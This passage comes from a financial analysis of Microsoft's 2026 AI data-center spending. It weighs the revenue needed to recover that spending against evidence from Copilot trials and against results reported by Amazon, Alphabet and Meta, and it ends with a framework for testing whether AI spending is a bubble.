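| 3 | $54 billion | $108 billion | $54 billion |
| 4 | $72 billion | $108 billion | $36 billion |
| 5 | $90 billion | $108 billion | $18 billion |
| 6 | $108 billion | $108 billion | None |

By the third year, the difference would equal about 35% of fiscal 2026's operating income, and it would then shrink to zero. If spending stays level for long enough, annual depreciation equals annual spending whatever lifetime the company chose, so a longer lifetime only postpones the cost.

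The chips' actual lifetime still matters in the sixth year. If they last six years, Microsoft would have $648 billion of them in use, counted at their original cost. If they last three, it would have $324 billion in use and would have to earn enough from half as many machines to cover the same depreciation.

Microsoft's spending has also risen. In July to September 2026, it spent $34 billion on short-lived assets, about three quarters of its $45.2 billion of capital expenditure, AlphaSense reports. At that pace, the first year's difference would be about $23 billion instead of $18 billion. Part of the increase in spending came from higher prices for memory and storage.

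### What $190 billion of spending must earn

This estimate uses the original forecast for calendar 2026, since the later $175 billion leaves out leases that Microsoft still has to pay for. It rests on these assumptions:

- Two thirds of the money, or $127 billion, goes on chips and other short-lived equipment, as in the June quarter.
- The chips last either six years or three, and have no resale value.
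- Everything else lasts 25 years, the life Microsoft now assumes for its data centers. Land lasts longer, and some cooling and electrical equipment probably won't last that long.
- Investors want a return of 10% a year on the original cost. This is a round number, not Microsoft's own target.

| Needed each year | Six-year chips | Three-year chips |
|---|---|---|
| To replace the chips | $21 billion | $42 billion |
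| To replace everything else | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| To give investors a 10% return | $19 billion | $19 billion |
| Total before running costs | $43 billion | $64 billion |

The calculation slightly overstates the cost because it applies the 10% charge to the full original spending every year, even after some of the money has come back. Treating the spending like a loan repaid in equal yearly amounts at 10% interest lowers the totals to $36 billion and $58 billion.

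Microsoft must also have these totals left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs are 30% of sales, it needs about $61 billion a year of extra revenue with chips that last six years, or $91 billion with chips that last three. The 30% is a reasonable guess, because Intelligent Cloud's direct costs other than depreciation were at least 17% of revenue in fiscal 2026, and overhead was another 17%, though overhead grows more slowly than sales.

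Higher component prices account for about $25 billion of the $190 billion, according to Huamani. That $25 billion bought no extra capacity. If component prices fall again, competitors could build the same data centers for less and undercut Microsoft's prices.

### Comparing the requirement with Azure's growth

Azure's revenue rose by about $31 billion in fiscal 2026, or $29 billion under the new definition. That is well short of the $43 billion to $64 billion required, but much of the equipment bought in 2026 was not yet bringing in revenue. It is fairer to compare each year's spending with the revenue growth that followed it.

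The next table does this using the same assumptions. Spending for the two fiscal years is the cash Microsoft paid for property and equipment plus the finance leases it took on. The last column subtracts 30% for running costs.

| Spending | Needed with six-year chips | Needed with three-year chips | Azure's later annual increase | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025: $85 billion | $19 billion | $29 billion | $29–31 billion | $21–22 billion |
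| Fiscal 2026: $141 billion | $32 billion | $47 billion | $43 billion | $30 billion |
| Calendar 2026: $190 billion | $43 billion | $64 billion | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The $43 billion increase is four times the $10.8 billion Azure added in July to September 2026 over the same quarter of 2025. Fiscal 2026 and calendar 2026 overlap by six months, so the last two rows partly cover the same spending.

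If the chips last six years, Microsoft's fiscal 2025 spending narrowly passes this test and its fiscal 2026 spending just misses. If they last only three years, both fail by a wide margin. Whether the investment pays off therefore depends heavily on how long the chips keep earning money.

The test is too strict in one way, because it charges Azure for all the new equipment, though Azure gets only part of it. According to AlphaSense, Nadella argued in October that the returns should come from several layers of products running on the same machines.

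But the test is too generous in another respect. Some of Azure's growth came from better use of older machines, and Microsoft would have had at least part of that growth without the new spending. The extra revenue also has to last as long as the chips do. A machine that earns enough in 2027 but half as much in 2029 would pass this test and still lose money.

Azure's revenue was running at $133 billion a year in July to September 2026. To earn another $61 billion, it would have to grow 46%, slightly less than the 48% it had just achieved. If the chips lasted three years, it would need another $91 billion, or growth of 69%.

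## Whether business customers gain enough to keep paying

To earn back its 2026 spending, Microsoft needs at least $61 billion a year of extra revenue for as long as the equipment lasts. Companies may buy AI for a year or two out of curiosity, or because their competitors have it. They will keep paying for six years only if it lowers their costs or raises their sales by more than they pay for it. The same applies indirectly to OpenAI's spending on Azure, which depends on OpenAI's own customers continuing to pay.

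In April 2026 Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Microsoft's executives "who's paying for all this", because the technology managers his bank surveyed did not expect their overall budgets to grow faster. According to Microsoft's transcript, Nadella replied that the money would come from customers' lower costs or higher revenue. He later added that some would come from other parts of customers' budgets, such as operating expenses.

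Several kinds of evidence bear on whether customers are gaining that much. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seats sold | A manager agreed to pay | Employees may not use them |
| Use | Employees find the product worth opening | The tasks may have little value |
| Customers' own estimates | Users believe they save time | People guess badly, and enthusiasts are more likely to answer |
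| Measured output | Employees produce more | The extra output may be worth little to the business |
| Effect on profit | The business is better off | AI's effect is hard to separate from everything else |

### What 30 million seats show

A seat is a subscription for one employee. Businesses pay for about 450 million Microsoft 365 seats in all, according to The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*. By July 2026 more than 30 million of them, or roughly 7%, included Copilot. (The article's own figure of 3% was out of date.)

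At the list price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, though large customers usually pay less. To raise $61 billion from seats alone, Microsoft would have to sell about 170 million more. Copilot therefore can't justify the data centers without a lot of revenue from Azure customers or much higher spending per user.

In July Microsoft listed 505,000 Copilot seats for England's National Health Service (NHS), 200,000 for the bank HSBC, and at least 60,000 each for ten other organizations, including Boeing and Procter & Gamble. Some of the biggest buyers, including the consultancies Accenture, EY and KPMG and the Indian technology firms Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro, make money by helping other companies adopt AI. They therefore have a commercial reason to be seen using Copilot, whatever it does for their own work. Their announced orders come to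 roughly 1.6 million seats, about 5% of the total, which is too few to explain the growth.

Microsoft added 10 million seats between April and July, after subtracting cancellations. But around a third of all seats were less than three months old at the end of June, so few of those customers can have had to decide whether to renew.

Microsoft's figures on use are encouraging but vague. In July it said that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on par with Outlook and Teams, without defining engagement, and that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. It also said customers now reach "high usage" within days of installing Copilot, rather than months. Microsoft defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users opening Copilot at least once a month, a low bar for a tool meant to change how people work.

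Microsoft gave no new seat count in October, as Hood confirmed when an analyst asked. This is mild evidence that seat sales had slowed, though they may well slow every summer after the rush of contracts at the end of the fiscal year. Microsoft instead reported that daily users had risen nearly 50% in three months, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. Daily use is better evidence than seats, but it can also rise as customers hand out licences they bought earlier. Quartz (2026) reported that the NHS allots its licences by headcount and planned to bring in 200,000 users in the first six months.

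### What charging by use adds

Microsoft is adding usage charges to its per-seat pricing. Nadella described a seat as a package of basic usage rights, which customers like because they can budget for it. Customers then pay for any use beyond a certain level.

Seat revenue depends on what a manager expected when signing the contract, whereas usage revenue depends on what people have since decided is worth the money. Suppose a company buys 1,000 seats at $30 a month and only 200 employees use them. Microsoft still collects $30,000 every month until the contract ends, so the low use doesn't show in its revenue. If the company paid only for use, Microsoft's revenue would be low from the first month. In October Nadella added that the technology department typically pays for seats, while the part of the business that benefits pays for extra use.

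Programmers are furthest along in the shift to paying by use. GitHub Copilot's revenue grew more than 60% from one quarter to the next around its June switch to usage pricing, and the number of business seats kept rising. In July Microsoft began charging by use for Cowork, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that carries out tasks in several steps. Thousands of customers were paying within weeks, and by October the number of Copilot customers using paid credits had grown by more than 75% in a quarter. Microsoft gave no dollar figure, and Hood expected the shift to be slower outside coding.

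Usage revenue can also mislead, because an AI agent that fails at a task and tries again uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time. On the April call Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at RBC, mentioned companies whose AI use had got out of control, and in October Nadella said he did not want customers to feel they were "token maxing". A month of high usage may be a mistake that the customer will correct, but if it continues for a year, after the finance department has seen the bills, it is much stronger evidence that the customer finds AI worth paying for.

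Payments for usage can also replace payments for seats. In the spring, Microsoft blamed weaker renewals of Dynamics 365 on customers dividing their budgets between seats and usage. Revenue growth for Dynamics 365 then fell from 22% to 13% in one quarter, although exchange rates and a strong year-earlier quarter contributed. Meanwhile, customers' use of paid credits for its customer service products quadrupled. If software agents answer more of a company's inquiries, the company needs fewer employees to handle them and therefore fewer seats. Microsoft's gain is the revenue from usage minus the revenue lost from seats.

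### The claim of 43 minutes a day

Nadella's main evidence of a customer's results in July was the NHS, where he told investors a Copilot trial "showed it saved employees an average of 43 minutes per day". The figure comes from an October 2025 UK government release, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*. More than 30,000 staff in 90 NHS organizations had access to Copilot, but the release gave no method for the figure. Nadella also left out the qualifications in earlier statements. The release said only that Copilot "could save" 43 minutes, and Microsoft's own UK head called the figure "a reported 43 minutes".

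Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) noted that the results rested on staff members' own estimates. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, citing the magazine Private Eye, reported that a later freedom of information request showed the figure of 43 minutes saved a day came from 86 case studies in an evaluation by Accenture. Accenture sells Copilot installations to the UK government. The participating organizations nominated the cases themselves, and the 86 people were about one in 350 of those in the trial.

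The same evaluation reportedly contains two lower figures, 33 minutes a day and four hours a month (about 12 minutes a working day).

The government's release also gives reasons to doubt the higher figure:

- It equated 43 minutes a day with five weeks a year. That works only if staff work every weekday of the year, with no holidays.
- It put the savings from a full rollout at up to 400,000 hours a month. At 43 minutes a day, the 30,000 people in the trial would have saved more than that by themselves.
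- The 400,000 hours apparently came from a separate calculation. The release expected Copilot to save 83,333 hours of note-taking across a million online meetings a month, which is exactly five minutes a meeting. Another 271,000 hours came from 10.3 million emails, or about a minute and a half each.

The release's estimate of cost savings was based on 100,000 users. If the 400,000 hours are based on the same number, each user would save four hours a month, which matches the lowest figure in Accenture's evaluation.

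NHS England still went ahead with the purchase. In June 2026 it cited the 43-minute figure when it announced a deal worth about £120 million for 505,000 licences. The order shows that a sales claim persuaded a very large customer, but it is weak evidence of what staff will gain.

### What other trials found

Other parts of the UK government tested Copilot and published their methods.

| Trial | Licences | Design | Time saved per working day |
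|---|---|---|---|
| NHS | Over 30,000 | 86 nominated case studies | 43 minutes |
| Twelve government departments | 20,000 | Survey of users, no comparison group | 26 minutes |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Survey of users and non-users | 19 minutes |
| HMRC, the tax office | 3,000 | Licences allotted at random | About 12 minutes |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | Diaries, interviews and some observed tasks | Small savings on most tasks |

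The UK government's 20,000-person trial ran from September to December 2024. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) went further, surveying 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without it, and adjusting for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. But the licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and nobody had recorded how long tasks took before the trial.

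HMRC, the UK tax office, chose users at random instead of relying on volunteers, which kept enthusiasts from dominating the sample. Participants saved about 60 minutes a week after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for who answered the survey, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. Office Watch calls this carefully measured, but the figure is still based on employees' own estimates of the time they saved, and random selection doesn't make those estimates more accurate.

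HMRC's savings may be low because Copilot is less useful for tax work, rather than because the study used better methods. In the 20,000-person trial, tax workers reported saving only 11 minutes a day, the least of any group, according to Microsoft, and HMRC's result is almost the same.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used the most thorough method. For a week, users recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If a draft took 10 minutes instead of 25, the department counted 15 minutes saved. If the user threw the draft away, or did the task only because Copilot was available, the department counted the 10 minutes as lost.

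Copilot still saved time on writing tasks, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with it than without it. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only 32% of users returned diaries and the department interviewed only six colleagues without Copilot. A small change in a department's output would also be hard to detect in a three-month pilot.

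All these trials used versions of Copilot from 2025 or earlier. Microsoft's products have improved a lot since then, so the savings in late 2026 are probably larger.

Even the low estimates of time saved would easily cover the price of a seat. If an employee costs $50 an hour (an invented figure), Copilot pays for itself by saving 36 minutes a month. Saving twelve minutes a day adds up to about four hours a month, worth about $200. The employer breaks even if employees use about a seventh of that time productively, leaving aside the cost of training staff and checking for Copilot's mistakes. So whether Copilot saves 12 or 43 minutes a day matters less than what employees do with the time. Users in the DWP trial reported moving to work they considered more valuable, which may be true but won't show up in a budget.

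### From time saved to output and profit

Studies of programmers come closer to measuring output, because changes to code are recorded. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer doubled. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality held up. However, an output target gives employees a reason to produce more of whatever the company counts, and a pull request can be large or trivial.

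Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

So much extra coding could produce so few extra releases if other work takes up most of the time. Suppose coding takes 36 of every 100 hours needed to release a program, and testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take the other 64. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to 13 and the total falls to 77, so the team can release 30% more software. The 36 hours are invented to fit that result. Unless the team also sped up the other work, releases would rise by only 56% even if coding took no time at all.

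A 30% increase in releases would be a large gain for most companies if customers wanted the extra software, so the downloads are the more worrying result. They also make Microsoft's figures for GitHub harder to interpret. AI agents opened more than a third of all pull requests there by October, and growth in pull requests brings Microsoft revenue immediately, whether or not anyone uses the software.

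Profit is the strongest test, and the evidence on it is the least encouraging. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, where even a small effect counted. That share was the same as before, although spending on AI had risen sharply. The companies in the 37% could each be gaining more than they used to, but the flat share gives no sign that the benefits were spreading to more companies.

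US Census Bureau figures suggest that demand still has room to grow. Fortune reported in December 2026 that about a quarter of US businesses were using AI, as were more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The survey counts businesses, most of which are small, so it understates how much of the economy uses AI. It also doesn't measure what businesses gained from using it.

### Late benefits or early buying

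Optimists and skeptics can both account for this evidence. Optimists think the gains are real but arrive late. A company that speeds up one step has to reorganize the others before it can sell more or spend less, and until then it pays for the software while its work is disrupted. This view predicts the gap between coding and releases. Microsoft is acting on it by placing 6,000 engineers and industry specialists with customers to help them redesign their work. In trials of this approach, it had completed more than 330 projects for 164 customers.

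Skeptics think companies are buying ahead of benefits that may never come. In their view, managers fear being left behind and rely on figures like the NHS's 43 minutes, and nobody checks the results until the contract ends. Microsoft's 6,000 specialists also fit this view, since a product with obvious benefits would need less help.

The optimistic view seems better supported for coding, where customers pay by use and output has risen. For general office work, the trials make it plausible that Copilot is worth $30 a month, but there is little evidence that customers would pay several times as much. At the present price, Microsoft would have to sell seats to more than a third of its remaining Microsoft 365 users to raise the extra $61 billion, so it needs some customers to pay several times the current price.

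A renewal is better evidence than a first order, because the customer has already used the product. The few examples so far are positive. Microsoft reported that nine of the 12 departments in the 20,000-person trial kept their licences. HMRC went on to buy 32,000 and planned 50,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly, despite time savings of only around 12 minutes a day. But these are government departments, which don't have to make a profit, and Microsoft gave no renewal rate for Copilot on its earnings calls in April, July and October.

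One-year contracts signed during the rush of April to June 2026 will expire in mid-2027, and three-year contracts in 2029. If the benefits are only delayed, most customers should renew for at least as many employees at a similar price, and each should spend more on usage. If customers bought too early, usage revenue should weaken first, because they can cut usage before their contracts end.

Microsoft's newest subscription, E7, will make renewals harder to interpret because it combines Copilot with the most advanced Office package and tools for managing identities and AI agents. Customers had bought millions of E7 seats by October. A company may renew E7 mainly for the other products, so usage charges will be a better measure of how much those customers value Copilot.

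## How Microsoft compares with the other large AI spenders

Amazon and Google sell the same kind of computing as Microsoft's Azure, often to the same customers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is building data centers on a similar scale, mainly for its own use. If demand for AI is as strong as Microsoft reports, these companies should be seeing it too. Amazon and Google also publish the profits of their cloud businesses, but Microsoft does not.

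### Making the figures comparable

April to June 2026 was Microsoft's fourth quarter but the second quarter at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Oracle, which also rents out AI computing, ends its quarters a month earlier, so its results cover a slightly different period.

Microsoft and Google define "cloud" differently. *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud* (Moyo, 2026) gives revenue of $59.3 billion for Microsoft Cloud, 2.4 times Google Cloud's $24.8 billion, but the Microsoft figure includes online Office subscriptions. Azure alone had revenue of $29.4 billion, 19% more than Google Cloud. That slightly understates Azure's lead, because Google Cloud's revenue includes Workspace, Google's rival to Office.

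Capital expenditure is harder to compare because Microsoft counts equipment when it arrives and includes finance leases, while Amazon usually reports the cash it paid. For April to June, Amazon (2026) reported paying $54.2 billion for property and equipment, 32% more than Microsoft's $41 billion. But Amazon's unpaid bills for property and equipment rose by $10.7 billion, and it took on $0.6 billion of finance leases. Adding these gives $65.5 billion on roughly Microsoft's definition.

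| April–June 2026 | Microsoft | Amazon | Amazon's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | $41 billion | $54.2 billion | 32% |
| Cash paid | $35.8 billion | $54.2 billion | 51% |
| Equipment received, plus finance leases | $41 billion | $65.5 billion | 60% |

The headline figures therefore understate the gap by almost half. Some of Amazon's spending has little to do with AI, though. Its 2026 plan also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

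Meta uses another definition of capital expenditure, which adds its repayments on finance leases to the cash it pays for equipment. Microsoft's finance lease repayments came to $3.1 billion in fiscal 2026, so this difference is small.

### The four companies side by side

The table uses Azure's new definition. AWS is Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business.

| | Microsoft (Azure) | Amazon (AWS) | Alphabet (Google Cloud) | Meta |
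|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue, April–June 2026 | $29.4 billion | $42.2 billion | $24.8 billion | No large cloud business |
| Growth on a year earlier | 42% | 37% | 82% | – |
| Cloud revenue, July–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $46.0 billion | $30.7 billion | – |
| Growth on a year earlier | 48% | 39% | Over 100% | – |
| Capital expenditure, July–September | $45.2 billion | $75.9 billion | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
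| Free cash flow, April–June | $19.6 billion | −$7.7 billion | −$5.9 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Backlog, June | $678 billion | $496 billion | $514 billion | – |
| Backlog, September | $677 billion | $578 billion | $568 billion | – |
| Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | About $170 billion | About $220 billion | About $200 billion | $135–145 billion |

Alphabet's latest results and spending plan come from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Its September backlog comes from the quarterly filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon's September backlog and capital expenditure come from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese report on its earnings call.

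The sources for the June backlogs are weaker. Rivkin's *Amazon.com (AMZN:NASDAQ)*, an investment firm's note, gives Amazon's backlog, and FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, a brief results summary, gives Google Cloud's. Microsoft's backlog also includes Office contracts, so comparing backlogs overstates the company's lead in cloud computing.

### Growth in percentages and in dollars

Google Cloud grew about twice as fast as Azure in the June quarter. It also added more revenue in dollars, despite being the smaller business. Alphabet (2026) attributed the growth mainly to Google Cloud Platform, which competes directly with Azure.

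| Increase in quarterly revenue on a year earlier | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $11.4 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Google Cloud | $11.2 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Azure | $8.7 billion | $10.8 billion |

The last Google Cloud figure comes from comparing $30.7 billion with the $15.16 billion that investingLive (2025) reported for the same quarter of 2025. Azure added the least revenue in both quarters, although it grew faster than AWS. Google may have won customers from Microsoft, or it may have had more machines to offer while Microsoft was short of them, and revenue figures can't show which.

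Growth sped up at all three businesses at the same time, so Azure's growth cannot have come mainly from taking the others' customers. The shortage also extends beyond Microsoft. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up", D'Innocenzio reported.

Amazon's and Google's cloud profits are better evidence of whether rental prices cover the cost of the machines than anything Microsoft publishes. AWS's operating income was 39% of its revenue in the June quarter, up from 33% a year earlier. Google Cloud's was 36% in the September quarter. Both figures are after depreciation, so neither business was selling computing at a loss if its equipment lasts as long as it assumes. But many of their machines, like Microsoft's, are new and still in their most profitable years.

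Amazon and Microsoft also get similar cloud growth for their money. In the year to June, Amazon spent $177 billion on property and equipment, including finance leases, and Microsoft spent $141 billion. In the following quarter, AWS's revenue was growing by about $52 billion a year and Azure's by $43 billion. That is 29 cents of extra annual revenue per dollar of spending at Amazon and 31 cents at Microsoft. Amazon's true figure is probably higher than Microsoft's, because the $177 billion also paid for warehouses and delivery.

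### Why Microsoft still has cash left over

In the June quarter, Amazon's operations brought in $45.4 billion in cash, and equipment sales and incentives added $1.1 billion. Amazon spent $54.2 billion on equipment, which left free cash flow of −$7.7 billion. Microsoft's free cash flow was $27.3 billion higher. About $10 billion of the difference came from Microsoft's stronger operations and about $17 billion from its lower spending. If Microsoft had spent as much on equipment as Amazon did, it would have had about $1 billion left.

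So Microsoft's cash flow is positive more because it has limited its purchases than because of how much its business earns. Some of that restraint only delays payment, because Microsoft leases so much of its data center space. A company that leases a data center spreads the payments over 15 or 20 years, while one that builds its own pays for it within a few. In June, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, compared with $130.5 billion for Alphabet in September.

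The gap in free cash flow between Microsoft and the other large spenders widened over the summer. Alphabet's free cash flow fell from −$5.9 billion in the June quarter to −$9.1 billion in the September quarter, and Meta's turned negative, at −$2.1 billion. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of −$42.4 billion for the year to September, compared with −$7.6 billion for the year to June. Its September quarter was therefore $34.8 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025. Microsoft expected its free cash flow to stay positive throughout fiscal 2027.

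Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow turned negative within a year. It fell by $33.6 billion, from the $24.5 billion reported in Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion* to about -$9.1 billion. Higher capital spending accounted for $27.5 billion of the drop, and weaker operating cash flow for the other $6 billion. The $5.2 billion European fine in Alphabet's filing would explain most of that $6 billion if the company paid it during the quarter. In *Alphabet earnings*, written after the June results, Morningstar expected free cash flow to remain negative in the coming quarters.

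Each company has covered its shortfall differently:

- Amazon borrowed. Its long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion in the first half of 2026.
- Alphabet sold $84.8 billion of its own shares, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway.
- Meta bought back no shares in the June quarter, when capital spending used up almost all of its operating cash, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

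Microsoft returned $10.2 billion to its shareholders in the June quarter while reducing its debt over the year.

A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable. Amazon's operating income rose 43% in the June quarter, and its $123 billion of cash and securities nearly matched its long-term debt. Meta had slightly more cash and securities ($90.3 billion) than long-term debt ($83.7 billion), according to Verdict. If these companies stopped expanding, they would probably have plenty of cash again after paying for what they had already ordered.

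Luke Lango, an independent analyst quoted by Gerut, called Alphabet's trouble a "'how do we pay for it' problem" rather than a lack of demand, which fits the accounts. Of the three claims people make when they call AI a bubble, Alphabet's results make fragile financing more plausible and idle capacity less plausible. But the two are connected, because a company that has sold shares and ordered chips expecting rapid growth will have trouble paying if that growth comes late, and a much bigger problem if it never comes.

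### Meta, which has no cloud to rent out

Meta's revenue in the September quarter was $64.6 billion, of which $63.1 billion came from advertising, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Its data centers earn money indirectly. Better AI can choose posts that keep people on Instagram longer, which makes room for more advertisements, and it can pick advertisements that people are more likely to respond to, which raises their price. Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, which together produce growth of about 25%, close to the 26% it reported.

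Meta's growth is impressive, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of it came from the new machines. Advertising revenue would have grown somewhat without them, and the models Meta trains for its Muse assistant may take years to make any money. Azure's customers pay for computing directly, so its revenue is a much clearer measure of the return on Microsoft's spending.

Meta's profits have not kept up with its sales. Meta (2026) reported operating income of $13.0 billion for the September quarter, down 37%. Much of the fall came from a $9.9 billion legal settlement over the protection of young users, according to *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진* (정, 2026). Without the settlement, operating income would have risen 11%, less than half as fast as revenue. Microsoft's operating income rose 21% in the same quarter, slightly faster than its revenue.

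Meta also has fewer options if it has overbuilt. Unlike Microsoft, it would have to build a rental business or find a few large tenants before it could rent out spare machines. It may also need outside money for longer. Meta told shareholders that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026).

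### Combined spending and commitments

The four companies plan to spend a total of about $730 billion in 2026, with Microsoft accounting for a little under a quarter. The total combines figures based on different definitions of capital expenditure, and it excludes the $15 billion of leases that Microsoft reclassified. It will probably be much higher in 2027, because Alphabet expects to spend $300 billion that year and Amazon told investors that its spending would rise significantly.

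Microsoft's original $190 billion plan would need an estimated $61 billion a year in extra revenue if the chips last six years, or $91 billion if they last three. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet together plan to spend about $605 billion, counting the reclassified leases. At the same ratios, they would need $194 billion or $290 billion a year.

Azure, AWS and Google Cloud had combined revenue of $110 billion in the September quarter, or $440 billion a year. That revenue would have to grow 44% to meet the lower requirement and 66% to meet the higher one, and it had just grown 56%. Much as with Microsoft alone, the spending therefore looks justified if the chips last six years and rapid growth continues for another year or so, but not if the chips last only three years.

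This is a rough test. It is too strict because it counts Amazon's satellites and the machines behind Google's search engine as costs that cloud customers must cover. It also assumes that Amazon and Alphabet split their spending between chips and buildings the way Microsoft does.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach $1 trillion of annual revenue within five to ten years. AWS's September pace was $184 billion a year, so reaching $1 trillion would require growth of about 40% a year over five years, or 18% a year over ten. The slower growth would be much easier to achieve, but AWS would then take longer to earn back what Amazon is spending now.

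Future commitments are larger than a year's spending. In September, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Leases that had not yet begun bring its total to about $1.05 trillion. Microsoft's closest comparable figure, from June, is $558 billion, which covers purchases, construction and leases not yet begun. Together, the two companies had committed to pay about $1.6 trillion.

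Alphabet had also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centers and power equipment. If a data center's tenant stops paying, Alphabet may have to pay instead. The guarantees cost it little while AI companies are healthy, but it would have to honor them while its own cloud customers were cutting back.

### Three backlogs, a few customers

Microsoft's backlog was flat between June and September, while Amazon's rose by $82 billion and Google's by about $54 billion. Together, the three backlogs totaled $1.8 trillion in September. A few AI developers have signed contracts with more than one of these companies, so confidence in AI may be less widespread than the total suggests.

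OpenAI accounts for more than a third of Microsoft's backlog. It has also committed to using Amazon's own AI chips on a large scale and signed a new agreement with AWS between July and October. Anthropic has large commitments to both Microsoft and Amazon, and it also rents Google's chips.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion in total. At least $44.9 billion of that is with Microsoft, which leaves up to $850 billion for everyone else. If all of the remainder were for AWS and Google Cloud, it would equal about three quarters of their combined backlog, the revenue they expect from signed contracts. The real share must be smaller, because some of the money is not for computing and some presumably goes to other suppliers. But if even half of it went to those two companies, Anthropic would account for 37% of their backlog.

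Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet each count only their own contract with Anthropic, so their combined backlog does not count any contract twice. But Anthropic's failure would reduce all three backlogs at once. An investor who owns shares in all three companies has therefore spread the risk less than it seems.

Some double counting is possible when the sellers rent from each other. Amazon's October release lists Meta and Oracle among the companies that signed new AWS agreements. If an AI developer rents machines from Oracle and Oracle rents that capacity from AWS, Oracle and AWS can both count revenue from the same demand. Alphabet's backlog also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, but that is only 3% of the total.

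The sellers' reported profits also depend on these customers because the sellers own part of them. Amazon's net income for the June quarter was $62.6 billion, more than triple that of a year earlier. This included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly on its investments in Anthropic. Microsoft's gain on Anthropic in the same quarter was $3.2 billion. Comparing net income would make Amazon look far more profitable than Microsoft, although Amazon's operating income was about a third lower.

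### Whether Microsoft is typical

Microsoft is seeing demand fairly typical of a large cloud company, though its growth in dollars is, if anything, slightly smaller than that of its peers. An investor who had seen only Microsoft's July results could reasonably have guessed that AWS and Google Cloud were also growing quickly and short of machines. That guess would be less reliable for a company like Meta, which doesn't sell computing on that scale, or for a small cloud company that depends on one or two customers.

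Microsoft was the only one of the four companies with much free cash flow in the June quarter, and its debt was falling while Amazon's nearly doubled. If AI revenue arrived two years late, Microsoft could probably wait. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta also have strong businesses, but at their current rate of spending they would need lenders or shareholders to keep providing money during those two years, when the case for AI looked weakest.

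A slowdown at those companies could still hurt Microsoft by reducing funding for its customers. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, a Microsoft customer. If Amazon had to save cash, it could cut new investments in AI developers more easily than it could abandon half-built data centers.

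## How to test the claim that AI spending is a bubble

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta now need outside money to keep building at their present pace, so AI spending depends partly on what investors believe about it. People make three different claims when they call AI a bubble, and each needs its own test. Share prices are direct evidence for or against only one of them, though news reports often treat a jump or fall in prices as settling whether AI is a bubble.

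| Claim | What to measure | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices are too high | The profit growth that the price requires | Required growth well beyond what large companies achieve |
| Companies are overbuilding | Capacity in use, rental prices, revenue growth | Idle machines, or rents that don't cover their cost |
| Financing is fragile | Debts and commitments against the cash to pay them | Builders or customers that can't pay without new money |

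### What the July jump in Microsoft's shares measured

Microsoft's shares closed at $390.54 on July 29, 2026. That day the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell more than 1,100 points amid worries about AI spending and inflation, according to Gerut's *Microsoft’s stock has biggest one-day gain since 2008* (2026). Microsoft published its results after the close, and its shares rose about 9% in after-hours trading, when few people trade and prices are less reliable. Gerut reported that they rose as much as 17% the next day, to $456. The shares finished that day up 15%, at about $449, and kept rising on July 31, according to ABC News' *Why is Microsoft stock soaring?* (2026).

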